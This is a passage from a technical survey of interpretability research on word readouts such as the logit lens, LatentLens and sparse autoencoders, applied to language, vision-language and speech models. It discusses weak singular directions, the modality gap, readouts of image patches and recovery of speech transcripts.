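Each v_i is a direction of the state, a_i is the pattern of changes it causes across the vocabulary, and the singular value σ_i is the size of those changes. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 dimensions, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th. Some neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after that point. These neurons add length to the state without directly changing the scores, and normalisation then shrinks the rest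 of the state in proportion.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the weakest 5 percent of directions "dark" because the logit lens is most likely to miss them. In Llama 2 models, the state at the first position of a text was almost entirely dark, and attention heads with nothing useful to retrieve attended to that position. This suggests that the dark directions give such heads somewhere to attend, rather than carrying information over long distances without affecting the next word, as Cancedda had suspected.

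Later experiments partly revived the original idea. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, shuffled the dark components of every position except the first in layers 20 to 23. They then gave the model passages containing a planted falsehood and checked whether it favoured the passage's answer over the alternative. Qwen3-8B normally did so in 88 percent of cases, but in only 22 percent with the dark components shuffled. Shuffling directions of medium strength, matched for the damage they did to ordinary text prediction, only reduced the figure to 81 percent. Accuracy on questions about cities that the model had to answer from memory fell only from 100 to 99 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shuffling the dark components had a much smaller effect, reducing the figure from 83 to 65 percent. In Qwen3-8B, then, a component that hardly shows in the scores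 was essential for using the passage.

A weak direction can matter even at the last layer, where only the scores remain to be computed. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both scores equally does not affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change to their difference can reverse it. A direction can be weak because it has little effect on the scores of most of the vocabulary, yet still separate "cup" from "glass".

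Xu tested this in ten open models by replacing the component in the weakest 5 percent of directions with its average. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the scores less but changed the predicted probabilities several times more on average. However, depending on the model, the total change in the prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of the documents. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that weakly amplified directions are unimportant. In a printed list, the only visible effect might be that the first two words change places.

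These experiments used text, so they don't show how much of an image patch's content lies in weak directions. It could well lie there, because attention can retrieve it without using W_U.

### How a short list misleads

A list can also misrepresent what a state contains. One cause is that the cut-off returns words even for a state that resembles none of them. The scores don't reliably reveal this. Krojer and colleagues found that a higher logit lens score doesn't necessarily mean a more interpretable word. The hubs in LatentLens cause a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the Jacobian lens's top words at some positions. They don't know whether those words were noise, stood in for concepts without a single-token name, or reflected real content that they failed to recognise.

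A word list can also show the model's prediction of the next word instead of the state's content, as in the earlier example of "potato" for a patch that reads "couch". This happens in text too. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the fragment "ook", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, but in the last few layers it returned "edly", the rest of the word. "Orange" reflects the subject the model was concentrating on, and "edly" the text it was about to write. At an image patch the model normally has no next word to write, so a reader can't use its output to tell content from prediction.

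Subword fragments such as "edly" can also be ambiguous, because a reader who sees only the list can't tell whether the fragment belongs to "repeatedly" or "allegedly". For image patches, Krojer and colleagues report that the logit lens often returns fragments, punctuation, characters that cannot be displayed and unrelated Chinese words. Phrases are split up too. A "prompt injection" is an instruction that someone hides in a document to hijack the model reading it. The Jacobian lens shows this as separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together.

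Lists also turn quantities into categories. The word "left" doesn't indicate how far left something is. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text, the Jacobian lens returned "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The state could represent an approximate magnitude or contain several competing answers, and the list doesn't show which.

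In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, a linear probe recovered the count from a model's states with an R² of 0.997, explaining 99.7 percent of the variation. From the same states, the logit lens named the right number at most 23.4 percent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because R² gives credit for near misses, unlike accuracy. These states were averages over several positions. At the position where the model gives its answer, the lens was right 41.6 percent of the time. The vocabulary contains names for numbers, so a missing word can't explain the failures. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* attributes them to the model encoding the count along directions that don't line up with its output vocabulary.

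A list also loses the binding between concepts. A reader can't tell from the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" what has eight of what, and "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" fit both a red cube beside a blue ball and a blue cube beside a red ball. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that models represent such relations in a form that a list of words cannot show. In images, patch position restores some of the structure, because "red" and "cube" at the same patch probably describe the same object, but only some, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches.

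### The modality gap

All of these distortions can affect text as well as images, but image vectors also tend to lie in a different region from text vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap. They studied CLIP's image and text encoders, which are trained contrastively, to pull matching pictures and captions together and push mismatched ones apart. The image and text vectors still occupied completely separate regions. With all vectors scaled to a length of 1, the average of 5,000 image vectors was 0.82 away from the average of the matching text vectors.

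Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the encoders are initialized and how they are then trained. A neural network tends to place all its outputs in a narrow cone. In three trained encoders, two for images and one for text, the average cosine similarity between the outputs for different inputs was about 0.5, compared with roughly 0 for unrelated directions in a space this large. In a ResNet (an image network) with random weights, it was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so two encoders' outputs are already separated before training. Contrastive training then preserves the separation. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two encoders' outputs towards each other by hand, the training loss went up.

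Later studies dispute the role of the starting point. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that the gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few dimensions account for it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the previously proposed causes, still found a gap, and concluded that contrastive training produces it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) surveys the proposed explanations, which also include insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions. Two of the studies it covers found that closing the gap after training can reduce performance. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of how the gap emerges.

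These findings may not carry over to a model like LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, but similar gaps appear inside language models. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projected image and text states onto three shared axes at each layer. In models that place visual tokens in the input sequence, the two groups formed separate narrow cones in the middle layers and merged by the last layers. In models that inject visual information at each layer, the groups stayed apart throughout. Three axes capture only the largest differences, so groups that merge in this projection may still differ in other dimensions.

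*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the vision encoder, which has already processed images before they reach the language model. At the input, a word's nearest neighbours are mostly variants of the same word, while in the paper's example an image patch's nearest neighbours are patches of related content. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, visual states changed little from one layer to the next through layer 10, while text states changed abruptly at layer 7.

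As further evidence, they copied states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. This hardly affected the output at the image positions, with a KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 at the text positions. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because overwriting the text positions also overwrites the position that produces the answer, which almost guarantees a large effect. The small effect at the image positions could mean that the late layers make little use of them, even if the states there have changed since the early layers.

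A difference that all visual states share can dominate a word readout. Write a visual state as h = m + r, where m is the average visual state and r is what distinguishes this patch. Ignoring normalisation, the score of word j is

w_j · h = w_j · m + w_j · r

The first term is the same for every patch. For example, it might give "the" 6 points and "cat" and "dog" none. If one patch's own part adds 3 points to "cat" and another's adds 3 to "dog", "the" still ranks first for both. Subtracting m removes the shared term, so the readout returns "cat" for the first patch and "dog" for the second.

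### Patches that decode to punctuation

Something close to this happened in a study by Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*. They applied the logit lens to image patches in layers 26 to 28 of a vision-language model and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. To find out what was responsible, they collected the embeddings of words in training captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The leading components were nearly the same for several different text datasets. They then removed those components from the visual states:

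v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · k_i) k_i

In this formula, m is the average text embedding, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the leading components. After the removal, the word decoded from one patch changed from "a" to "doorway". Words decoded from other patches changed from "by" to "refrigerator", from "in" to "man", and from "and" to "water".

The published examples cover 11 patches in four images, which is too few to say how often the method works. But they illustrate the difference between a poor vocabulary and a short list well. Removing a component from a state cannot add information to it, so the evidence for "refrigerator" must already have been there, and the word must have scored too low to appear on the list.

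The same reasoning applies to the linear probes that Saini and colleagues trained to detect 80 kinds of object. The probes did better at every depth once the text components were removed, but a linear probe could in principle have ignored those components by giving them zero weight. The information was therefore already available to a linear method, and removing the components made it easier for the probe to learn.

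Saini and colleagues go further and argue that training forces visual states too far into the region of text, where the main text directions mask visual detail. They support this with an alignment score, which was high in the early and middle layers. The score is the share of a visual state's length, measured from the text average, that lies within the main text directions.

A high alignment score is compatible with a wide modality gap, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that image and text states form separate cones in the middle layers. For example, if text states lie between −1 and 1 on a single axis and all visual states lie at 10, the alignment score is 100 percent, although the two groups don't overlap.

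The commas may also appear simply because they are common tokens. Cancedda found that one singular value of W_U in the Llama 2 models is much larger than the rest, and that its direction largely reflects token frequency. A state with a large component along such a direction will favour common tokens, whatever else it contains. This also happens without images. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts and got "the", "a" and commas. After filtering out part of the spectrum, it got content words such as "activation" and "hidden". Function words at the top of a list are therefore weak evidence that language has overwritten vision.

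A model's answers provide better evidence that it uses the text components. When Saini and colleagues removed these components while the models were running, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture. On the AMBER benchmark, LLaVA's score for such errors fell from 9.2 to 6.7, and Qwen's fell from 5.1 to 4.2. On a second benchmark, LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the picture, with recall falling from 77.9 to 75.1 percent, so some of its improvement may reflect more cautious descriptions. Qwen's recall didn't fall. These results show that the removed components influence the output, but not that they represent habits of language, because removing any large component that all patches share would also make the differences between patches more prominent after normalisation.

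The readout still carries the risk of forced choice, because a filter that suppresses common words will put less common ones at the top whether or not they fit the image. "Refrigerator" is informative only if it appears at patches that show a refrigerator and not at others.

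## What word readouts recover from images, and what they miss

Photographs with labelled objects allow a direct check on a word readout, because "refrigerator" should appear at the refrigerator's patches and not elsewhere. Neo and colleagues ran an early check of this kind on LLaVA-1.5 in 2024 and were surprised that the logit lens worked on image patches at all.

### Object words in LLaVA-1.5

The researchers first found where the model keeps information about an object. They used COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. They selected 4,318 pictures with a small object that the model could identify normally but not when noise covered it, which excluded objects that the model guesses from the rest of the scene. They then replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, and counted how often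 the model's description no longer mentioned the object.

Replacing the object's own patches, about 13 out of 576, removed the object from a third of the descriptions. Replacing the adjacent patches as well, about 33 in total, raised the figure to 72 percent, compared with 2 percent for 40 random patches. Much of the information about an object is therefore in the patches at its location, but some is in the patches next to it. The percentages are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 images rather than the full 4,318. Even so, the difference is too large to be chance, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed a stronger effect.

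Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and found that patches began to decode to words for what they showed in the later layers. In 170 pictures with larger objects, they counted the object patches whose top word was the name of the object's class. On average, 23.7 percent of the patches met this criterion at each picture's best layer, which was typically around the 26th of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5 percent did.

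The measure counts only the class name, so it excludes other correct words. On a patterned sweater, for example, the lens returned "swe" and "diam", presumably the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond". But the measure overstates what someone could recover without the labels, because they wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Some words also appeared at the wrong patches. In a picture of apples, the lens returned number words in the background, possibly a count of the apples. Neo and colleagues replaced those background tokens with the average token, which contains nothing about this picture. The model's description stayed the same, and the lens still returned the number words. They must have come from other positions through attention, or from the language model's own tendencies. A word at a patch therefore does not always describe that patch, and these words had no visible effect on the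 output.

Neo and colleagues tested which layers use an object's patches by blocking attention from those patches and their neighbours to the last text position, about ten layers at a time. On 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", blocking layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82 percent of its original level. Blocking every layer reduced it to 67 percent, so some of the information must reach the last position by another route, perhaps through earlier text positions.

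In Gemma 4 12B, the image positions stop mattering quite abruptly. Ogata and Nakashima added strong noise to them after a single layer and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. With noise at any layer up to the 20th, accuracy was no better than the 64.5 percent it would get by always giving the more common answer. From layer 24 of 48 onwards, the same noise left accuracy at 95 percent or more. For this question, a word read out at an image position in the upper half of the network describes a state that no longer affects the answer.

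Object words can still help check a model's claims. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) studied hallucinated objects, which a model mentions although they aren't in the image. In middle and late layers, real and hallucinated objects attracted equally strong attention to some region of the image. But under the logit lens, that region decoded to the object's name only if the object was real. Some hallucinations came from a confusingly similar region and disappeared when the region was masked. Others persisted, apparently because the model expected the object in such a scene, and the words decoded from image patches can't explain those.

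### LatentLens on fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues checked whether the words were relevant instead of requiring an exact match. They also tested many more models: nine they had trained and six existing ones, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each of the nine trained models, they sampled 100 patches from 100 pictures and examined them at nine layers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the readout's five words and the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and asked it to judge whether at least one word was relevant.

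The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check the judge, which agreed with them 84.4 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for such a loose question, although the same researchers had designed the method.

Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens returned a relevant word for 68 percent of the patches, the embedding lens for 32 percent and the logit lens for 24 percent. The results of the two older methods varied widely with the language model. With OLMo-7B, the embedding lens found relevant words for 34 to 62 percent of patches from the input onwards, but with Qwen2-7B it stayed below 20 percent. The logit lens stayed below 25 percent in the early layers of all nine trained models. In the late layers, it reached 60 to 80 percent for the models built on OLMo but rose little for three other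 combinations of language model and encoder. LatentLens stayed mostly between 60 and 85 percent across all layers.

The tuned lens didn't close the gap. It scored higher than the logit lens in only one of Krojer and colleagues' four tests, by 1.8 percentage points, and scored up to 9.1 points lower in the others. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved results in the early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 points in the last ones.

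LatentLens found relevant words for 55 to 62 percent of patches in Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger relative of the model in which Neo and colleagues found so few class names. The criteria differ too much for a direct comparison, but Neo and colleagues' 6.5 percent is probably due more to the logit lens and strict scoring than to a lack of object information.

#### Why early patches look like later text

Krojer and colleagues found that input patches match text from the middle layers in all six existing models as well as their own. They suggest that the vision encoder has already combined each patch with its surroundings, so the patch enters the language model in a form that a word reaches only after several layers of processing in context.

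During training, the resemblance also develops first in the layers nearest the input. Krojer and colleagues tracked one model over 12,000 training steps. After 1,000 steps, LatentLens found relevant words for 67 percent of patches in the first two layers but only 17 percent in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75 percent.

For printed text, LatentLens's output depended on the image encoder. With CLIP, it returned the printed word itself, as in the "couch" example. With DINOv2, which never learned from text, it returned generic words such as "screenshot". At least in this case, the readout seems to reflect what the encoder provides, since we would expect less difference between encoders if the language model were simply supplying plausible words.

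#### The correction for hubs

Three of the existing models originally did much worse in some layers. LatentLens averaged only 33 to 35 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and Qwen2-VL-7B also had a marked drop. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to the hubs described earlier. After they removed the hubs by rescaling, at every layer roughly 50 to 80 percent of patches had a relevant word, with the same judge and pictures.

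The 68 percent average appears to include the uncorrected figures, so it is probably somewhat too low. Before the correction, the fault in the comparison could have been mistaken for evidence that larger models have less readable patches.

### What counts as interpretable

The judge counted a word as relevant if it named something visible in the region, described an associated idea such as an activity or a mood, or named something elsewhere in the picture. For example, if the five words for the cat's ear were "sofa" and four unrelated ones, the ear would count as interpretable if there were a sofa anywhere in the picture.

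Among the relevant words from ten of the models, 65 percent named something visible in the region, 19 percent were associations and 16 percent referred to other parts of the picture. These are percentages of words, not patches, so they don't show what share of patches had at least one word for their own content. That share must be below 68 percent unless every patch with a relevant word had one that named something visible there.

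Accepting one word in five also raises the score considerably. If each word had an independent 20 percent chance of being relevant, the chance of at least one relevant word would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

which is almost exactly the reported average. Real lists contain near-synonyms, so their words tend to be right or wrong together, and the true share of relevant words could be well above 20 percent. But "68 percent of patches are interpretable" doesn't mean that 68 percent of the words are correct.

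To see what the result depends on, Krojer and colleagues retrained the model that combines OLMo-7B with CLIP under several different conditions:

| Change | Patches with a relevant word | Words in common with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear map as the connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
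| Trained to answer only "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

Changing only the random seed replaced half of the words, though the new ones were similar in meaning. Each word in the list is therefore one of several that would have fit, and small differences between two models' lists may not reflect a real difference between the models.

The model in the last row was trained only to classify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, and its patches no longer resembled the words they had resembled before. This supports the earlier point that ordinary training doesn't require a patch to resemble a word. Here, the resemblance depended on training the model to write captions. Still, 38 percent of its patches passed because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

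Another baseline is a connector trained for only 100 steps, with which about 12 percent of patches had a relevant word. LatentLens's 68 percent is far more than it would get by returning arbitrary words, but the right baseline is somewhere between 12 and 38 percent rather than zero.

#### The limits of the captions

Krojer and colleagues expect LatentLens to do worse on specialised scientific images and on cultural settings that its captions rarely describe. In three of the models, a random 1 percent of the stored caption states still gave relevant words for 67 percent of patches, compared with 72 percent for the whole collection. A smaller collection mainly makes the descriptions less precise.

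They also tried writing new phrases for 20 patches that already had a relevant word. GPT-4o repeatedly varied the best existing phrases, and they kept only the variants closest to the patch's state. This produced a closer match for 17 of the 20 patches, and for seven of them the closest word changed. In one case, "beef", from a caption about a sign, was replaced by "meats". The top word therefore depends partly on which sentences are in the collection.

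The phrase around a word is often more useful than the word alone. When the researchers compared the two for 50 patches with a relevant top result, the phrase was better for 64 percent and misleading for 8 percent. They didn't give the judge the phrases, because full sentences led it to find associations that weren't there, so the 68 percent doesn't measure the phrases' accuracy.

#### Relevance without evidence of effect

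In an appendix, Krojer and colleagues tell a reviewer that they don't know whether these words reflect something that influences the model. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable patches to compare the damage to captions, but left out the results because some language models behaved oddly.

Caption scores give an indirect reason for caution, since a patch can evidently resemble a relevant word without the model being good at describing the picture. The models with DINOv2 wrote the worst captions, yet their patches were about as interpretable as the others'. With Llama 3 as the language model, LatentLens found relevant words for 77 percent of patches with DINOv2 and 62 percent with SigLIP.

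### Text features instead of words

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, came to a less favourable view of the early layers. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a linear map between them. In place of vocabulary entries, they used the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

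h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature, b is a constant, and most of the coefficients cᵢ are zero for any given state. Researchers describe a feature in words by looking at the texts where its coefficient is large. Venhoff and colleagues used a public set of autoencoders trained on text, one for each layer. Because the language model was frozen, the autoencoders remained valid after it was connected to the image encoder.

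If an image patch is made of the same features as text, the dictionary should rebuild its state accurately from a few of them. Using 5,000 examples, Venhoff and colleagues found that the reconstruction error and the number of active features both fell with depth and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. For another 1,000 examples, they excluded very common features, took the three strongest remaining at any patch, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions clearly matched something in the picture. The share of matches rose steeply at about the same depth.

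They conclude that the vision encoder's output is poorly matched to the early layers, whereas LatentLens found relevant words there. These results may be compatible because the two methods compare patches with text from different sets of layers. An autoencoder for layer 2 captures only the features of text at layer 2. If a patch at layer 2 already resembles text from layer 8 or 16, that autoencoder will reconstruct it badly, but LatentLens can find the match because it searches several layers at once.

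The length of the vectors may also contribute to the reconstruction error. If the vectors for visual tokens are much longer than those for text tokens in this model too, an autoencoder fitted to text would reconstruct them poorly whatever their direction. The error alone therefore doesn't show that the early states lack features that can be described in words.

The matching test is also limited because it takes the three strongest features from the whole picture. It can show that some patch in a picture of a dog activates a "dog" feature, but not that this patch shows the dog. The model was also weak, scoring 39.6 percent on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, compared with 62 percent for LLaVA-1.5. A model with a more flexible connector, or one whose language model had adapted to images, might match text features earlier.

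### What the words leave out

Nouns make up 45 to 50 percent of the words LatentLens returns. In the nine trained models, colour words account for 5 to 6 percent in the early layers and about 3 percent in the late layers, while words for shape and texture stay below 1 percent throughout. Krojer and colleagues caution that people who write captions mostly name objects, so these proportions may reflect the captions more than the patches.

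The logit lens can recover some attributes as well as object names. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches on a plate decoded to nothing meaningful in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. In other examples from the same set, "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. With only five sampled patches per object, these examples can't show how often attributes appear.

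Questions about attributes and relations are harder. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, found that the logit lens is limited in detecting hallucinations about attributes or spatial relations. This fits the earlier point about binding, since the words "cup", "plate" and "left" don't indicate which object is on the left.

Phukan and colleagues use the language model's states from intermediate layers, averaged over the words of its answer, instead of single vocabulary entries. The averaged state can reflect the whole answer, including which object is on which side, so it is a better reference vector for checking an existing claim. It doesn't provide a list of the relations in a picture, because it can only be computed once there is an answer.

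#### Axes for objects, positions and colours

In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) analysed visual tokens without using words. They ran 740 COCO images, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B with no accompanying question. At each layer, they applied independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values across the patches are as statistically independent of one another as possible. The method uses no labels for what the pictures show. To interpret an axis, they looked at the 100 patches with the highest values on it.

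In Qwen3-VL, one axis responded to broccoli and another to zebras. Other axes responded to image patches near the upper left or the lower right, regardless of what the patches showed. Kitano and colleagues counted an axis as object-selective if most of its top 100 patches showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if those patches' coordinates varied by less than the width of one patch.

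Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three models and less common towards the middle. They became more common again in the late layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but in Qwen's late layers position-selective axes increased instead. Fewer object axes don't necessarily mean less information about objects, since the same information could be spread over several axes. Qwen showed a similar pattern with 74 axes instead of 740, and the 74-axis results were similar across random seeds.

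There is much less evidence for colour. Kitano and colleagues show two axes whose top patches are black, but they didn't count colour axes or measure how these axes change with depth. The examples also don't show a limit of word readouts, since "black" is an ordinary word.

The object criterion has a weakness too, because it doesn't require the 100 patches to come from different pictures, and one picture in LLaVA has 576 patches. An axis that responded to a single photograph of a large zebra would therefore count as an axis for zebras. The published examples do cover several pictures, so this weakness can't explain all of the object axes, but it could inflate their number.

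Position is the strongest candidate for something a short list of words misses. A phrase like "upper left" covers a large part of a picture, while a position-selective axis locates a patch to within about one cell of the grid. Kitano and colleagues showed that position lies along identifiable axes, but they didn't test whether a word readout of the same states would also detect it. They also made no changes to these axes, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

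#### How much of an image state lies among the text directions

Ogata and Nakashima measured the overlap between images and text more generally. They fed Gemma 4 12B 124 pictures and a written description of each, averaged the states for each input, and found the 20 directions along which the text states varied most. At the input, images and text varied along almost entirely different directions. The overlap peaked at layer 19 of 48, just before the depth where the image positions stop mattering. At that layer, the text directions still captured only 34 percent of the variation among the images.

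The result suggests that the main differences between images aren't simply the main differences between their descriptions, even where the two are most alike. It doesn't show that words miss the other 66 percent. Twenty directions from 124 descriptions are a tiny sample of what text can express, and a direction with little variation can still carry important information. The averages also remove any differences between patches of the same picture.

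Mixtures of many words can come much closer to the original image vectors because their precise weights, like the full set of scores, can carry information that a short list of words leaves out. *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Words* (2024) replaced a model's image vectors with weighted combinations of text embeddings, and the model's performance remained close to the original. The replacement lost some information but kept most of what the model needed.

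### Training patches to produce words

If a readout gives poor words for a patch, one option is to change the model. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B so that the logit lens would work better on them. They used pictures in which people had drawn a box around an object and named it. For a cat, their Logit Lens Loss is

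loss = −mean log p(cat | patch in the box) − mean log(1 − p(cat | patch outside the box))

where p is the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at the last layer. The first term rewards the word inside the box, and the other term penalises it everywhere else. They added half of this loss to the ordinary loss on text. W_U stayed fixed, so training moved the patches towards the words and not the reverse.

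The gradient shows how direct this is. For a single patch in the box, with final state h, it is

∂loss/∂h = Σ p(j) w_j − w_cat

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and w_j is token j's row in W_U. Training moves h in the opposite direction, towards the row for "cat" and away from the rows of the words that the lens currently favours. The ordinary loss has a gradient of exactly zero at the same state, because no later layer remains to carry information from there to the text. Ordinary training can influence these final states only indirectly, through its effects on earlier layers and shared weights.

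Esmaeilkhani and Latecki turned the lens's scores for a described object into an outline and measured its overlap with the true outline. In Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap on one dataset was 54.5 percent after fine-tuning on text alone and 65.9 percent with the added loss. The ratio of an object's average score inside its box to its average over the whole picture roughly tripled. They describe this as preserving what the visual tokens already contained, and say the loss isn't meant to teach new concepts.

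Some evidence supports that view. Before any fine-tuning, the lens's outlines for Qwen2.5-VL already had a 53.2 percent overlap on the same dataset, so the model already had considerable information about where things were. Fine-tuning on described objects also made the models' answers more accurate when they pointed to the centres of objects from categories that weren't in their training data. For LLaVA-1.5, the median error fell from 12.95 to 9.21 pixels. In a test of whether an object is present, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 90.5 to 93.9 percent, although the added loss used box locations that ordinary training on yes-or-no answers doesn't use.

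But the loss also trains the model to produce the word at the last layer. The answer doesn't depend on a patch's final state, so a model can learn to produce "cat" there only because doing so lowers the loss. A box around a cat also contains some carpet and wall, and the loss rewards "cat" at those patches too. After such training, "cat" at a patch partly means that the patch is inside the box a person would have drawn.

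Esmaeilkhani and Latecki blame the original models' poor readouts on attention, which they say mixes text into the visual tokens and dilutes their content. But the picture usually comes before the question. In that order, its patches can't attend to the question, and *Encoded but Unused* notes that the words decoded from them depend only on the image. A simpler explanation is that the final states get zero gradient in ordinary training, so they aren't trained to keep a readable word.

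The pointing results don't show how much of the content was already in the model and how much the loss added, because the model gave its answers as coordinates in text. A more direct test would leave some categories out of the box training, then check whether the logit lens finds their names at the right patches. If it did, the loss would have made existing content easier to read in general. If only the trained words improved, the lens would mostly be returning labels people supplied.

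## What word readouts recover from speech and sound

Unlike a photograph, a recording of speech has a transcript. Once researchers have aligned the transcript with the sound, they can see which word each audio position covers and check whether a readout returns it. The recording also carries paralinguistic content, which is everything the transcript leaves out, such as pitch, loudness, emotion, and the speaker's age and identity. Researchers can therefore use the same recording to test how well word readouts recover both the spoken words and this other content.

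Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, draws the line between the two for any given question. If A is the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer, the audio's advantage over the transcript is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the topic of a news report, the difference is close to zero. For emotion or sarcasm it can be large, because a cheerful "fine" and a bitter "fine" have the same transcript.

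A word readout is likely to favour the transcript over the tone of voice. The vocabulary contains the spoken words, and the language model can apply what it learned from text about how words follow one another to speech that resembles text. It had no tone of voice to learn from in text. The vocabulary also contains "sad", but a sad speaker rarely says the word, and a model that predicts the next word seldom assigns it a high probability.

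### How much of the transcript appears

Billa studied two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, on 1,000 recordings. At each of nine layers, Billa used the logit lens to find the top word at each position examined, then calculated the share of those words that appeared anywhere in the transcript. For Ultravox, Billa examined only the audio positions, and the share was practically zero through layer 12, 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.34 at layer 31. For Qwen2-Audio, Billa examined all positions, and the share peaked at 0.23 at layer 28.

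These figures are rough because a decoded "the" counts as a match if "the" appears anywhere in the transcript, and Billa gives no baseline for chance matches. Some of the output was also closer to paraphrase than transcription. Where the speaker mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens on Ultravox gave "the House of Commons in July".

Linear probes recovered loudness and, less accurately, pitch from the same layers. In Ultravox, the R² for loudness fell from 0.86 at layer 0 to 0.83 at layer 31, and the R² for pitch fell from 0.37 to 0.31. In Qwen2-Audio, loudness fell from 0.92 to 0.86 and pitch from 0.63 to 0.48. Pitch therefore became somewhat harder to recover with depth, while loudness changed little. The early layers, where the lens found almost no transcript words, already carried most of the variation in loudness.

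The lens also misses part of the transcript. Billa took the words the lens decoded from Ultravox's layer 31 and gave them as a transcript to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the language model inside Ultravox. On news topics, the copy scored 88.1 percent and Ultravox 86.7, and the two agreed almost perfectly. On whether a sentence was positive or negative, the copy scored 51.3 percent, about chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2. The decoded words were enough to identify a topic because a few keywords such as "football" suffice, but they often lacked "not", which can reverse a sentence's sentiment. Ultravox's internal representations evidently still carried the negation.

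It is harder to judge whether speech models use the voice to recognise emotion. When Billa erased the directions for pitch and loudness from Ultravox's states, the model's accuracy on emotions in television dialogue fell only from 40.8 to 37.7 percent. Billa advises caution in reading this as a sign that the model ignores the voice, because erasing 159 random directions cut accuracy to 18.9 percent, so the task is sensitive to almost any damage. Comparing the models' accuracy gives clearer evidence. A pipeline in which a language model received only a transcript from the recogniser Whisper scored 51.8 percent on the same dialogue, higher than either speech model with access to the sound.

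### Three readouts of the same spoken words

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines models that use a 500-entry codebook to turn sound into discrete units, which join the text tokens in the vocabulary. Training sequences switch between text and speech mid-sentence. For example, "the monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech units, and "tree" as text again. The model learns to predict each next token, so speech positions have training targets, unlike image patches in LLaVA. The target is usually another speech unit, or a written word just before a switch to text, and training never pairs a spoken word with its own spelling.

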